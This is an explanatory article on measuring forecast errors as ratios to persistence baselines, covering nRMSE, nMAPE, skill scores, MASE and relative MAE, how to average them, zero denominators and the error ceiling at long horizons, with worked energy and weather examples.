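# Forecast errors as ratios to a persistence baseline: how they are built and what values above one mean

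## What a persistence forecast is and why errors are compared with it

A persistence forecast repeats a past observation. If a region is using 900 megawatts (MW) of electricity now, one persistence forecast for this evening is 900 MW, and another is whatever the region used at the same hour yesterday. Neither requires a model or any knowledge of electricity. Forecasters of weather, hurricanes, sunlight, wind power and electricity demand compute persistence forecasts so they can compare a real model's error with the persistence error. They often divide the model's error by the persistence error. A ratio below one means the model did better, and a ratio above one means repeating the old observation did better.

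### Origin, horizon and target time

The *forecast origin* is the moment when a forecaster issues a forecast. The *target time* is the moment the forecast is about, and the *horizon*, or lead time, is the interval between the two. A forecast issued at noon for demand at 18:00 has a horizon of six hours. The observation at time $t$ is written $y_t$, and the forecast with origin $T$ and horizon $h$ is written $\hat{y}_{T+h|T}$.

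A model can forecast many horizons from one origin. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a live benchmark of forecasts for European power markets. Every model runs at 11:30 and forecasts each quarter-hour of the next day, so the horizons range from twelve and a half hours to a little over thirty-six.

Organisations can also measure a forecast's horizon from different starting times. The US National Hurricane Center releases each forecast three hours after the nominal time of the data behind it but counts the horizon from the data time, so its "12-hour" forecast reaches the public nine hours before the time it is for. The center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) dates this convention to 1967. Before then, a 24-hour forecast made from noon data and released at 16:00 was for 16:00 the next day, rather than noon as it would be now.

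### The naive forecasts

Suppose it is noon on a Wednesday, demand is 900 MW, and someone wants a forecast for 18:00. They could copy any of several past values. In the invented numbers below, demand at 18:00 turns out to be 1,040 MW.

| Naive forecast | Where the number comes from | Forecast for 18:00 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value persistence | Today at noon | 900 MW | 140 MW |
| Daily persistence | Tuesday at 18:00 | 1,060 MW | 20 MW |
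| Weekly persistence | Last Wednesday at 18:00 | 1,010 MW | 30 MW |
| Climatology, whole series | Average of all past hours | 850 MW | 190 MW |
| Climatology, by hour | Average of all past 18:00 readings | 1,000 MW | 40 MW |

*Last-value persistence* uses the latest observation for every future step. Business forecasters call it the naive, no-change or random walk forecast. It does badly here because demand climbs between noon and early evening while the forecast stays at the noon value. *Daily persistence* copies the value from the same time one day earlier, so it reproduces the climb, but on a Monday it copies a Sunday. *Weekly persistence* copies the value from seven days earlier, which matches the day of the week but uses an older observation. Daily and weekly persistence are also called *seasonal naive* forecasts.

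*Climatology* is a long-run average of either the whole series or only readings from the same hour or season. Genov and colleagues use a version that averages past values at the same time of day, within fourteen days either side of the date, over records that start in 2023.

A persistence forecast of sunlight has to account for the sun's movement, because the sun is much lower at 18:00 than at noon. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez, 2020) starts from the clear-sky index, which is measured sunlight divided by the sunlight that a model gives for a cloudless sky at that moment. *Clear-sky persistence* assumes that cloudiness stays the same, so it holds this index constant while the sun's position changes. If a solar farm receives 600 watts per square metre at noon, when a cloudless sky would give 800, the index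 is 0.75. If the cloudless value for 18:00 is 200, the forecast is 0.75 × 200, or 150 watts per square metre.

Researchers name these baselines inconsistently. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez point out that some use "smart persistence" for a forecast that holds the index constant and plain "persistence" for one that repeats the raw sunlight value, while others use "smart persistence" for an average of several recent index values. A reported improvement over "persistence" therefore means little unless the paper defines the term.

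### Three ways to measure an error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses each miss as a percentage of the observed value and then averages the percentages. For $N$ forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ with observations $y_i$:

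$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\hat{y}_i - y_i}{y_i}\right|$$

The meteorologists' reference site *Forecast verification* gives an example of ten temperature forecasts with absolute errors of 6, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 1 °C. The errors sum to 28, so the MAE is 2.8 °C. Their squares sum to 100, so the RMSE is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 °C. The single 6-degree error accounts for about a fifth of the absolute total but more than a third of the squared total. Someone especially concerned about large errors will therefore prefer RMSE.

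MAPE is the easiest measure to interpret. According to *Forecasting with fpp3*, a course text, a MAPE of 5 means a typical error of about 5% of the actual value. It is misleading when the observed value is near zero or the zero point is arbitrary. On the day of the 6-degree miss, the observed temperature was −1 °C, so the percentage error was 600%. In Fahrenheit, the same miss is 36%. For this reason, *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* restricts MAPE to data on a ratio scale, such as megawatts, where zero means none.

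### Why 5 MW or 4% means little alone

RMSE and MAE are in the units of the series, so series with larger values tend to produce larger errors. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* describes how this affected the M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. One statistician declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Another then showed that five series had dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little effect on them.

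Percentage errors adjust for the size of a series but not for how hard it is to forecast. Suppose an aluminium smelter draws 125, 126, 125, 124, 125 and 126 MW in successive hours, while a wind farm produces 125, 145, 120, 105, 130 and 115 MW. Both average about 125 MW, so an error of 5 MW is about 4% of either. One hour ahead, last-value persistence misses by 1 MW every time at the smelter and by 20 MW on average at the wind farm. A model with an MAE of 5 MW is therefore very good for the wind farm, but at the smelter its error is five times that of repeating the last meter reading.

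Forecasting difficulty also changes from year to year. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Hurricane Center's errors in forecasting storm intensity in the 2025 Atlantic season were larger than their five-year average. But an unusual number of storms had strengthened rapidly, which is hard to forecast, and the Center's margin over its naive baseline stayed close to the best on record. Its errors in forecasting storm tracks four days ahead were 14% below their five-year average. An easy season does not explain that improvement, because the baseline's errors at that range were, if anything, slightly larger than usual.

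### Accuracy and skill

Meteorologists distinguish *accuracy* from *skill*. Accuracy is how closely forecasts agree with what happened. *Forecast verification* follows the verification pioneer Allan Murphy in defining skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The American Meteorological Society defines skill in the same way and names random chance, climatology and persistence as possible references. Forecasts can become more accurate merely because the weather has become easier to forecast, and skill is meant to remove that effect.

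The reference forecast should need no expertise, because any expertise in it reduces the credit the model receives. Murphy's *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992) describes skill scores as comparisons with *naive* methods. The Hurricane Center's baseline for storm tracks, CLIPER5, combines the storm's current motion with the behaviour of past storms and uses no information about the state of the atmosphere. Cangialosi and colleagues treat its error as the "no-skill" level, though they acknowledge in a footnote that someone still has to estimate the storm's starting position and motion properly.

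Critics of the Center's baselines argued that the error of such a crude method does not measure how hard the forecasting was, and proposed an average of several good models instead. The Center tested this on the 1990 to 2009 seasons. CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors one day ahead, 40% three days ahead and 23% five days ahead. These results give decent support for using the baseline to compare whole seasons at short range, but rather thin support at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues themselves doubt that it is much use for judging a single storm.

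Genov and colleagues, more cautious still, divide every error by that of weekly persistence. They call the persistence error a common unit of comparison and deny that it measures difficulty. Weekly persistence makes large errors on wind power because last week's wind is a poor guide to tomorrow's, but a model with a good weather forecast can do far better. The error of a persistence forecast measures how far a series moves over some interval, not how predictable that movement was.

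### Why persistence became a usual reference

Anyone with a series to forecast can make a persistence forecast by copying observations they already have. The method also has no parameters, so two groups who apply the same persistence rule to the same data get the same numbers, and neither can tune the rule to make its own model look better. A climatology, by contrast, requires someone to choose which years to average and how wide a window to use. Genov and colleagues give the absence of fitting as one reason for choosing persistence. In *Interpretable Prototype-Conditioned Adaptation for Weather Forecasting* (2026), the baseline for a global weather model copies the last observed weather map to all twelve forecast steps, with no training.

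It can also be surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose that each value of a series equals the one before plus a random change:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ averages zero and nothing known at time $t$ helps to predict it. The best available forecast of $y_{t+1}$ is then $y_t$, and no amount of modelling will improve on it. Statisticians call this a random walk. Few real series are exact random walks, but many that change slowly come close over a short enough step, and there the room for a model to improve on the last value is small. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* makes the parallel point about seasonal naive forecasts, which are optimal when a value depends only on the value one season earlier plus noise. It also cites a finding from several businesses that half of their forecasts did not improve on no change at all.

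Such cases also occur outside weather and sales. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) covers attempts to forecast language models' monthly scores on ability tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, repeating the previous month's score gave the lowest mean absolute error of the methods compared, about 0.085, and clearly beat historical averages. Across a broader collection of twelve datasets, methods that modelled the trend did better than persistence, so the strength of the baseline depends on the series.

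A reference that is hard to beat gives a fairer measure of a forecast's skill. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, scored hypothetical forecasts against both a random reference and persistence, and found persistence the harder test of what a forecasting system adds. In solar forecasting, Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez value persistence because its error already reflects how hard each site is to forecast, which makes results from cloudy and clear places comparable.

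### What the baseline may use

The comparison is fair only if the baseline and the model use the same information, limited to what a forecaster could have had by the forecast origin. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) defines this limit for electricity auctions. If bidding closes at time $g$ and a trader needs an interval $\Delta$ to process data and submit an order, the admissible information is everything available at or before $g - \Delta$. An observation becomes available when it is published, which can be well after the time it describes.

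The difference matters for persistence because the forecast depends entirely on the latest observation. When Alfalah checked a British data feed, the newest demand figure was for a half-hour that had ended about 20 minutes earlier, and the newest wind figure was for one that had ended about 1.3 hours earlier. Genov and colleagues allow for such delays by giving every model wind, solar and demand readings only up to one hour before the cut-off. Under their rule, the last-value forecast in the noon example would copy the 11:00 reading. If that reading was 880 MW, the forecast would miss by 160 MW instead of 140 MW. A model that misses by 150 MW would then beat the persistence forecast that was possible at noon, although it would lose to one based on the noon reading.

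Daily persistence can also require a value that is not yet known when the forecast horizon is longer than a day. For a forecast made at 11:30 today for 18:00 tomorrow, the value one day earlier would be today's 18:00 value, which has not been observed yet. The latest available value from the same clock time is yesterday's, two days before the target.

Later corrections to the data are harder to spot. Alfalah downloaded the same British series in June and again in October 2026 and found that wind figures had changed on each of the last 32 days before the first download. The figures that changed typically moved by 0.9%, and demand moved by 0.2 to 0.3%. A baseline computed from today's archive may therefore use numbers that nobody had at the time. These revisions are small for electricity but not for hurricanes. CLIPER5 makes substantially smaller errors when it starts from the positions that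 analysts settle on after a storm than from the estimates available during it. The Hurricane Center therefore judges its recent forecasts against the version that runs on the live estimates.

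## Building the ratio: normalised RMSE, normalised MAPE and related measures

Most of the difficulty in dividing a model's error by the error of persistence is choosing which forecasts go into each error and how to average over days or sites.

### From forecasts to nRMSE and nMAPE

Fix a horizon $h$, say one hour, and collect every target time for which three numbers exist: the observation $y_i$, the model's forecast $\hat{y}_i$ and the persistence forecast $p_i$. Compute the RMSE of the model over those $N$ targets, compute the RMSE of persistence over the same targets, and divide. The MAPE ratio works in the same way:

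$$\text{nRMSE}(h) = \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{model}}(h)}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{pers}}(h)} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2}}$$

$$\text{nMAPE}(h) = \frac{\text{MAPE}_{\text{model}}(h)}{\text{MAPE}_{\text{pers}}(h)} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|\,/\,|y_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|p_i - y_i|\,/\,|y_i|}$$

Suppose a town's demand is 100, 120, 150, 140 and 110 MW in successive hours, and a model forecasts each of the last four values one hour ahead. The baseline is last-value persistence, which forecasts that each hour's demand will equal the previous hour's.

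| Outcome (MW) | Persistence forecast | Model forecast | Persistence miss | Model miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 115 | 20 | 5 |
| 150 | 120 | 135 | 30 | 15 |
| 140 | 150 | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 140 | 125 | 30 | 15 |

The squared errors sum to 2,300 for persistence and 575 for the model, so the RMSEs are 24.0 MW and 12.0 MW, and the nRMSE is 0.50. As percentages of the outcomes, the persistence errors are 16.7%, 20.0%, 7.1% and 27.3%, which average 17.8%. The model's errors are 4.2%, 10.0%, 7.1% and 13.6%, which average 8.7%. The nMAPE is about 0.49. The two ratios are close here, but in other cases they can rank the forecasts differently.

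The number of forecasts cancels in both formulas only because the model's errors and the persistence errors are summed over the same targets. Suppose the model crashed before the last hour and someone divided its RMSE on three targets by the persistence RMSE on all four. The ratio would be 10.8 / 24.0, or 0.45, instead of the 0.50 found on the three shared targets. It would be lower because the model missed an hour when demand was hard to forecast.

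Benchmarks handle such gaps differently. Genov and colleagues count only the days on which they scored both the model and the baseline. They consider this defensible because they run every model themselves, so no entrant can choose to skip a difficult day. In *fev-bench*, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) substitute the baseline's error when a model fails on a task, so the model's ratio for that task is one.

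### The skill score

A skill score turns the ratio round so that higher is better. Solar forecasters usually build it from the RMSE, and Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Metrics*, the documentation of a platform for evaluating solar forecasts, has the definition

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{ref}}} = 1 - \text{nRMSE}$$

when the reference is persistence. The town model has a skill of 0.50, or 50%. Other forecasters use the mean square error (MSE), which is the RMSE before the square root. The MSE ratio is the square of the nRMSE, so for the town it is 0.25 and the skill is 75%. Nothing about the forecasts has changed. A claim of "75% better than persistence" needs the error measure beside it.

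The two skill scores also differ when a model does worse than persistence. A model with an nRMSE of 1.2 has a skill of −20% by RMSE and −44% by MSE. The scores always have the same sign, because nRMSE is above one exactly when its square is.

Skill is also asymmetric, with a maximum of 1 for a perfect forecast and no lower limit. Halving the reference error gives a skill of 0.5, while doubling it gives −1. This matters when averaging skill over many sites.

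### Other quantities with the same name

Many papers write "nRMSE" for an RMSE divided by something other than a benchmark's error. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a tutorial on evaluation, use NRMSE for the RMSE divided by the average size of the observations. The Solar Forecast Arbiter divides by the capacity of the power plant. Other authors use the range or the standard deviation of the observations. For the town, with an assumed capacity of 200 MW, one set of forecasts has five different values:

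| Divisor | Size (MW) | "nRMSE" of the model | What a value of one means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 200 | 0.06 | The RMSE equals the whole capacity |
| Mean of the outcomes | 130 | 0.09 | The RMSE equals the average demand |
| Range of the outcomes | 40 | 0.30 | The RMSE equals the gap between highest and lowest |
| Standard deviation of the outcomes | 15.8 | 0.76 | Parity with always forecasting the test-period average |
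| RMSE of last-value persistence | 24.0 | 0.50 | Parity with persistence |

Only the bottom two rows compare the model with another forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation compares it with a form of climatology that always forecasts the average of the test period, which gives the reference an advantage because nobody knows that average in advance. Persistence scores about 1.52 on that scale, so here a constant forecast of 130 MW would have beaten it. Dividing by the capacity, mean or range only removes the units, so a model with an "nRMSE" of 0.09, normalised by the mean, may still lose to persistence.

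These divisors cancel if the forecaster applies the same one to both errors. For example, dividing both the model's RMSE and the persistence RMSE by capacity leaves their ratio at 0.50. The divisors in MAPE do not cancel, because MAPE divides each error by its own outcome before adding them up.

### Theil's U and relative MAE

The econometrician Henri Theil published two different statistics, and forecasters call both of them Theil's U. For forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ of outcomes $y_i$, the version that textbooks label $U_1$ is

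$$U_1 = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum y_i^2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum \hat{y}_i^2}}$$

$U_1$ lies between zero and one and involves no benchmark. The town model has a $U_1$ of 0.05, and persistence has a $U_1$ of 0.09. A forecast of zero for every hour would have a $U_1$ of exactly one. If $U_1$ were read as a ratio to persistence, almost every forecast would appear to be much better than persistence, including persistence itself.

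The version labelled $U_2$ does compare the model with no change. It measures both errors relative to the last observed value:

$$U_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \left(\frac{\hat{y}_{t+1} - y_{t+1}}{y_t}\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(\frac{y_{t+1} - y_t}{y_t}\right)^2}}$$

For the town, $U_2$ is 0.47, where one means that the forecast does as well as last-value persistence. A common simplification omits the division by $y_t$, which turns $U_2$ into the nRMSE defined above at a horizon of one step.

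Relative MAE, also written RelMAE or rMAE, is the model's MAE divided by the benchmark's. The town's misses sum to 45 MW for the model and 90 MW for persistence, so the ratio is 0.50. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, recommend reporting it for every new price-forecasting method, partly because trading costs tend to rise in proportion to the size of the miss, which squared errors do not reflect. They consider three naive benchmarks, namely daily persistence, weekly persistence, and a mixture that uses yesterday's prices from Tuesday to Friday and last week's on the other days. They choose weekly persistence because it is simpler than the mixture and captures the weekly cycle.

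Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, followed this advice on six years of German prices. Weekly persistence had an RMSE of 56.66 euros per megawatt-hour and an MAE of 30.66, and their best model had 22.75 and 12.45. The ratio of the model's error to that of persistence is about 0.4 on both measures, even though a few very large misses raise the RMSE of persistence to nearly twice its MAE.

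### MASE and its training-data denominator

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced in 2006, looks like relative MAE but takes its denominator from a different period. With $n$ observations in the training data,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

The numerator is the model's MAE on the test data. The denominator is the average absolute change from one observation to the next in the training data, which is the MAE of last-value persistence one step ahead. For seasonal series, forecasters often use the error of the seasonal naive forecast instead, which replaces $y_{t-1}$ with the value one day, week or year before.

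A MASE above one does not show that persistence beat the model on the forecasts under test. Suppose demand changed by 10 MW from hour to hour on average during training, and a model forecasts twelve hours ahead. In the test period, last-value persistence at that horizon misses by 60 MW on average and the model misses by 30 MW. The model's relative MAE is 30 / 60, or 0.5, but its MASE is 30 / 10, or 3, because MASE here divides by the one-hour training error. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about MASE values far above one because the denominator comes from an easier forecasting problem. They add that MASE values for datasets with different horizons are not comparable. Computing the training error at the same horizon as the forecast avoids this mismatch. If that error was also 60 MW, the MASE falls to 0.5, though the extra step makes the measure harder to compute and explain.

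Even at the right horizon, the training period may not resemble the test period. Lago and colleagues point out that MASE is lower when electricity prices spike in the training data but not in the test data than in the reverse case. They also object that two models trained on different lengths of history have different denominators. Suppose both have a test MAE of 5 euros, and the naive forecast had an MAE of 4 euros over one model's training period and 6 over the other's. The MASE values are 1.25 and 0.83, on either side of one, although the forecasts are equally accurate. Relative MAE avoids this because every model is compared with the same benchmark errors on the same test days.

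The mismatch also appears in large collections of series. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, sorted almost 48,000 monthly series into ten groups by how strongly their future values depended on their past ones. The median MASE of exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method, fell from 0.731 in the group with the lowest dependence to 0.516 in the group with the highest. The seasonal naive forecast appeared to get worse, with its median MASE rising from 0.839 to 1.235, because series with strong seasons had small seasonal naive errors during training, which shrank the denominator. The relative MAE of seasonal naive against itself would have been one in every group.

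Dividing a model's MASE by the baseline's MASE makes one the point of equal accuracy again. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides each model's average MASE on a series by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same test windows. The results table still has the heading "MASE", but the seasonal naive forecast scores exactly 1.000 and the best method 0.619. A value below one in that table does mean that the model beat the baseline on the test data.

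MASE has the practical advantage that a long training record rarely gives a denominator near zero, whereas a short test period can. Hewamalage and colleagues note that relative MAE needs several forecasts per series, because with only one it is just one absolute error divided by another.

### Averaging over days and series

Most published ratios summarise many days or series, and their value depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose persistence misses by 1 MW on a calm day and 49 MW on a windy day, while the model misses by 4 MW and 21 MW. The model's errors total 25 MW against 50 MW for persistence, so the ratio of pooled errors is 0.5, and the model appears to halve the error. The daily ratios are 4 and 0.43, and their average is 2.2, which suggests the model more than doubles the error.

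For this reason, Genov and colleagues pool the errors before dividing. For each series, they divide the model's total absolute error over all days by the baseline's. A calm day on which the baseline happened to be nearly right then contributes only its few megawatts of error. The RMSE version divides the model's total squared error by the baseline's and then takes the square root, which is different from using averages of daily RMSEs.

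Pooling over series of different sizes brings back the problem of the M-competition, where a handful of large series settled the ranking. Evaluators therefore tend to compute one pooled ratio per series and then average the ratios. Here the type of mean matters. Suppose a model halves the baseline's error on one series and doubles it on another, so that its ratios are 0.5 and 2. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that the model is worse. The geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ numbers, is

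$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$$

and halving and doubling cancel. The arithmetic mean also depends on which forecast sits in the denominator. Divide the baseline's errors by the model's instead, and the ratios become 2 and 0.5, with the same mean of 1.25. Each forecast is then 25% worse than the other.

Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued for the geometric mean in *How not to lie with statistics*, a 1986 article on summarising computer benchmarks that forecasters still cite. In 2013 Andrey Davydenko and Robert Fildes proposed a version for forecasting, the average relative MAE, which Hewamalage and colleagues describe. It weights each series by its number of test forecasts. If the ratio of 0.5 came from 30 forecasts and the ratio of 2 from 10, the weighted geometric mean would be 0.71.

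The choice of mean can even change which model ranks first. On a single series it cannot: Lago and colleagues observe that a new naive benchmark divides every model's MAE by the same new number, so the order stays put. Over several series, that protection disappears. Take a heat network and an office block, with these invented MAEs in kilowatts:

| Site | Model A | Model B | Daily persistence | Weekly persistence |
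|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat network | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Office block | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

Against daily persistence, model A has ratios of 1 and 0.5 (arithmetic mean 0.75), and model B has ratios of 2 and 0.25 (arithmetic mean about 1.13). Against weekly persistence the arithmetic means swap, so model B appears more accurate than the benchmark and model A less accurate. The geometric mean is 0.71 for both models against both benchmarks.

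Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, an article on measuring computer performance, reaches the same conclusion about rankings. The right mean depends on what the user cares about. If a megawatt of error matters equally on every series, the user should add up the errors in megawatts. If a 10% improvement matters equally on every series, the geometric mean is appropriate. Nematallah also argues that dividing by a baseline is unnecessary at best. For ranking models that is correct, because the geometric mean of the ratios is the geometric mean of the model's errors divided by that of the baseline's errors, which is the same for every model. But without the division, the ranking doesn't show whether the best model beats persistence.

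The geometric mean has its own weakness, which is that one ratio near zero can pull it down sharply. Suppose a model is 50% worse than persistence on nine series and almost perfect on the tenth, with a ratio of 0.01. The geometric mean of the ten ratios is 0.91, which looks like a 9% improvement, while the arithmetic mean is 1.35. Hewamalage and colleagues raise this problem and pass on the advice to report more than one kind of average. Shchur and colleagues clip ratios to between 0.01 and 100, which limits the influence of any single series but would leave the geometric mean in this example at 0.91.

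The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean hardly matters when the ratios are close together. For 0.9 and 1.1, the arithmetic mean is 1 and the geometric mean is 0.995. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) used both to average the ratios of each forecaster's score to those of the others, for forecasts of state-level case numbers in the United States, and found no substantive difference.

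A mean of the ratios, of any kind, does not show how much they vary. In the results of Genov and colleagues, climatology has a geometric mean relative MAE of 0.988 against weekly persistence over 22 series, which suggests that the two are about equally accurate. By type of series, however, the ratios are 0.63 for wind, 0.87 for solar, 1.17 for prices and 1.84 for electricity demand. Because climatology is far better than last week's value for wind and far worse for demand, the overall figure depends on the mix of series, which here is six each of wind, solar and prices, and four of demand. The benchmark weights every series equally, regardless of how much energy it represents.

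### Denominators near zero

Outcomes near zero can distort nMAPE, as they do MAPE. Suppose electricity prices in four hours are 80, 60, 40 and 0.50 euros per megawatt-hour. A model misses by 4, 3, 2 and 3 euros, and daily persistence by 16, 12, 8 and 1. The model's percentage errors are 5, 5, 5 and 600, and those of persistence are 20, 20, 20 and 200. The MAPEs are 154% and 65%, so the nMAPE is 2.4, while the nRMSE on the same four hours is 0.29. The last hour accounts for nearly all of the model's MAPE. Lago and colleagues find MAPE uninformative for electricity prices because hours with low prices dominate it. MAPE is undefined if any price is exactly zero.

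Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero for every hour has a MAPE of exactly 100%. Such a forecast would beat the model in this example, whose MAPE is above 100%. Some forecasters use the symmetric MAPE, which divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, but Lago and colleagues object that its statistical distribution has an undefined mean and infinite variance. The weighted absolute percentage error is steadier. It divides the sum of all the misses by the sum of all the outcomes, so it fails only if the outcomes are near zero throughout. Dividing the model's value by that of persistence cancels the sum of outcomes and leaves the relative MAE, here 12 / 37, or 0.32.

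A benchmark error near zero inflates every ratio in this section. The risk is greatest when each model error is divided by the matching benchmark error. If demand is the same at 14:00 as at 13:00, last-value persistence has zero error and the ratio for that hour is undefined. If the model is exactly right, the ratio is zero, which is a problem for the geometric mean. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists that mean as undefined for data containing a zero. Pooling many forecasts before dividing removes most such cases. For example, a solar farm produces nothing at night and both forecasts are usually exactly right, so those hours add nothing to the pooled sums, though MAPE would require a division by zero at each of them.

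Pooling does not help if the benchmark is nearly perfect throughout, as weekly persistence can be for an electricity meter that repeats itself from week to week. Similarly, an error of only 4% for the aluminium smelter gave a ratio of 5. Hewamalage and colleagues note that, in averages over many series, a very good benchmark on one series exaggerates the model's errors there, and a very poor benchmark understates them. MASE has the same problem when its training-data denominator approaches zero, typically for products that rarely sell. Shchur and colleagues checked their 100 tasks for such cases and found none. Where they do occur, the errors in megawatts or euros are more reliable than the ratio.

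## How the benchmark's error changes with the horizon

A model's ratio to persistence can fall as the horizon grows even though the model's own error is rising, because the persistence error in the denominator grows faster. For last-value persistence, that error depends on how strongly the series' values at the forecast origin and the target time are correlated. A short derivation gives the size of the error and the lowest ratio that a simple statistical forecast can reach at each horizon. Daily persistence follows a different rule, and a model's ratio against it tends to rise as the horizon grows.

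### From autocorrelation to error

Assume the series is *stationary*, meaning that its average $\mu$, variance $s^2$ and autocorrelations stay the same over time. The standard deviation $s$ is the typical distance of an observation from the average. Let $r$ be the autocorrelation at horizon $h$, the correlation between observations $h$ steps apart. It is close to 1 when the series changes little over $h$ steps, and 0 when a high value now doesn't make a high value $h$ steps later any more likely.

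Last-value persistence and climatology are both special cases of a forecast that mixes the latest observation with the average:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = w\,y_t + (1-w)\,\mu$$

A weight $w$ of 1 gives persistence and a weight of 0 gives climatology. If $d_t = y_t - \mu$ is the departure from the average at time $t$, the forecast misses by $d_{t+h} - w\,d_t$. Both departures have variance $s^2$, and their product averages $r s^2$, so the MSE is

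$$\text{MSE}(w) = s^2\left(1 + w^2 - 2wr\right) = s^2\left[(1 - r^2) + (w - r)^2\right]$$

The last term is zero when $w = r$, so the best mix weights the latest observation by the autocorrelation. Suppose a wind farm's output has a mean of 50 MW, a standard deviation of 20 MW, and an autocorrelation of 0.8 at the forecast horizon, and the farm is producing 80 MW now.

| Forecast | Weight $w$ | MSE | Forecast now | RMSE |
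|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value persistence | 1 | $2s^2(1-r)$ | 80 MW | 12.6 MW |
| Climatology | 0 | $s^2$ | 50 MW | 20.0 MW |
| Best mix | $r$ | $s^2(1-r^2)$ | 74 MW | 12.0 MW |

Persistence has a squared error $(1-r)^2 s^2$ higher than the best mix, and climatology's is $r^2 s^2$ higher. The two are equally accurate when $r = 0.5$. Persistence is more accurate at higher values of $r$, and climatology at lower ones.

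Murphy remarked in 1992 that meteorologists had known for more than thirty years when climatology beats persistence, and that a mix of the two beats both, but had hardly used either fact in scoring forecasts. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) applies these results to solar forecasting and uses the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon as the main guide to choosing a reference.

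The mix of climatology and persistence is called CLIPER, or *damped persistence* because it shrinks the current departure from normal towards zero. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) uses a version of it as a baseline for AI weather forecasts weeks ahead. The baseline averages the week before the forecast, subtracts the seasonal normal, shrinks the remainder and adds it to the normal value for the target date.

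### The ceiling at 1.41

As the horizon grows and $r$ approaches zero, the outcome and the old observation used to forecast it become uncorrelated. Their variances then add, so the persistence MSE approaches $2s^2$ and the RMSE levels off at $\sqrt{2}\,s$, about 1.41 times the RMSE of climatology.

Averaging several old observations removes some of the extra variance. If $n$ observations are unrelated to the outcome and to one another, the MSE of their average is $s^2(1 + 1/n)$. The RMSE is 1.41 $s$ for one observation, 1.22 $s$ for two and 1.05 $s$ for ten, and it approaches the climatology error as $n$ grows. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez forecast sunlight up to eight hours ahead at seven stations in Uruguay and southern Brazil by averaging different numbers of recent clear-sky index values. The best number grew with the horizon. Beyond 4 hours 20 minutes, on average across the sites,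 climatology beat every short average.

The ceiling holds only if $r$ is not negative. If high values tend to follow low ones, the RMSE of persistence can exceed the ceiling, reaching $2s$ when $r = -1$. A strong daily cycle can make $r$ negative, since demand at four in the afternoon is a poor forecast of demand at four in the morning.

A model's error can reach the same ceiling. Some weather models continue to produce realistic weather long after they can no longer predict the real weather. At that range their forecasts resemble random draws from the climate, as old observations do, so the ratio of their error to persistence approaches one. If a model instead forecasts the climate average, its ratio approaches 0.71.

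### The lowest ratio the mix can reach

Dividing the error of the best mix by the error of last-value persistence gives its nRMSE:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2(1-r^2)}{2s^2(1-r)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

The variance cancels, so the ratio depends only on $r$. When $r$ is close to 1, the ratio is roughly $1 - (1-r)/4$, so the possible gain over persistence is only about a quarter of the gap between $r$ and 1.

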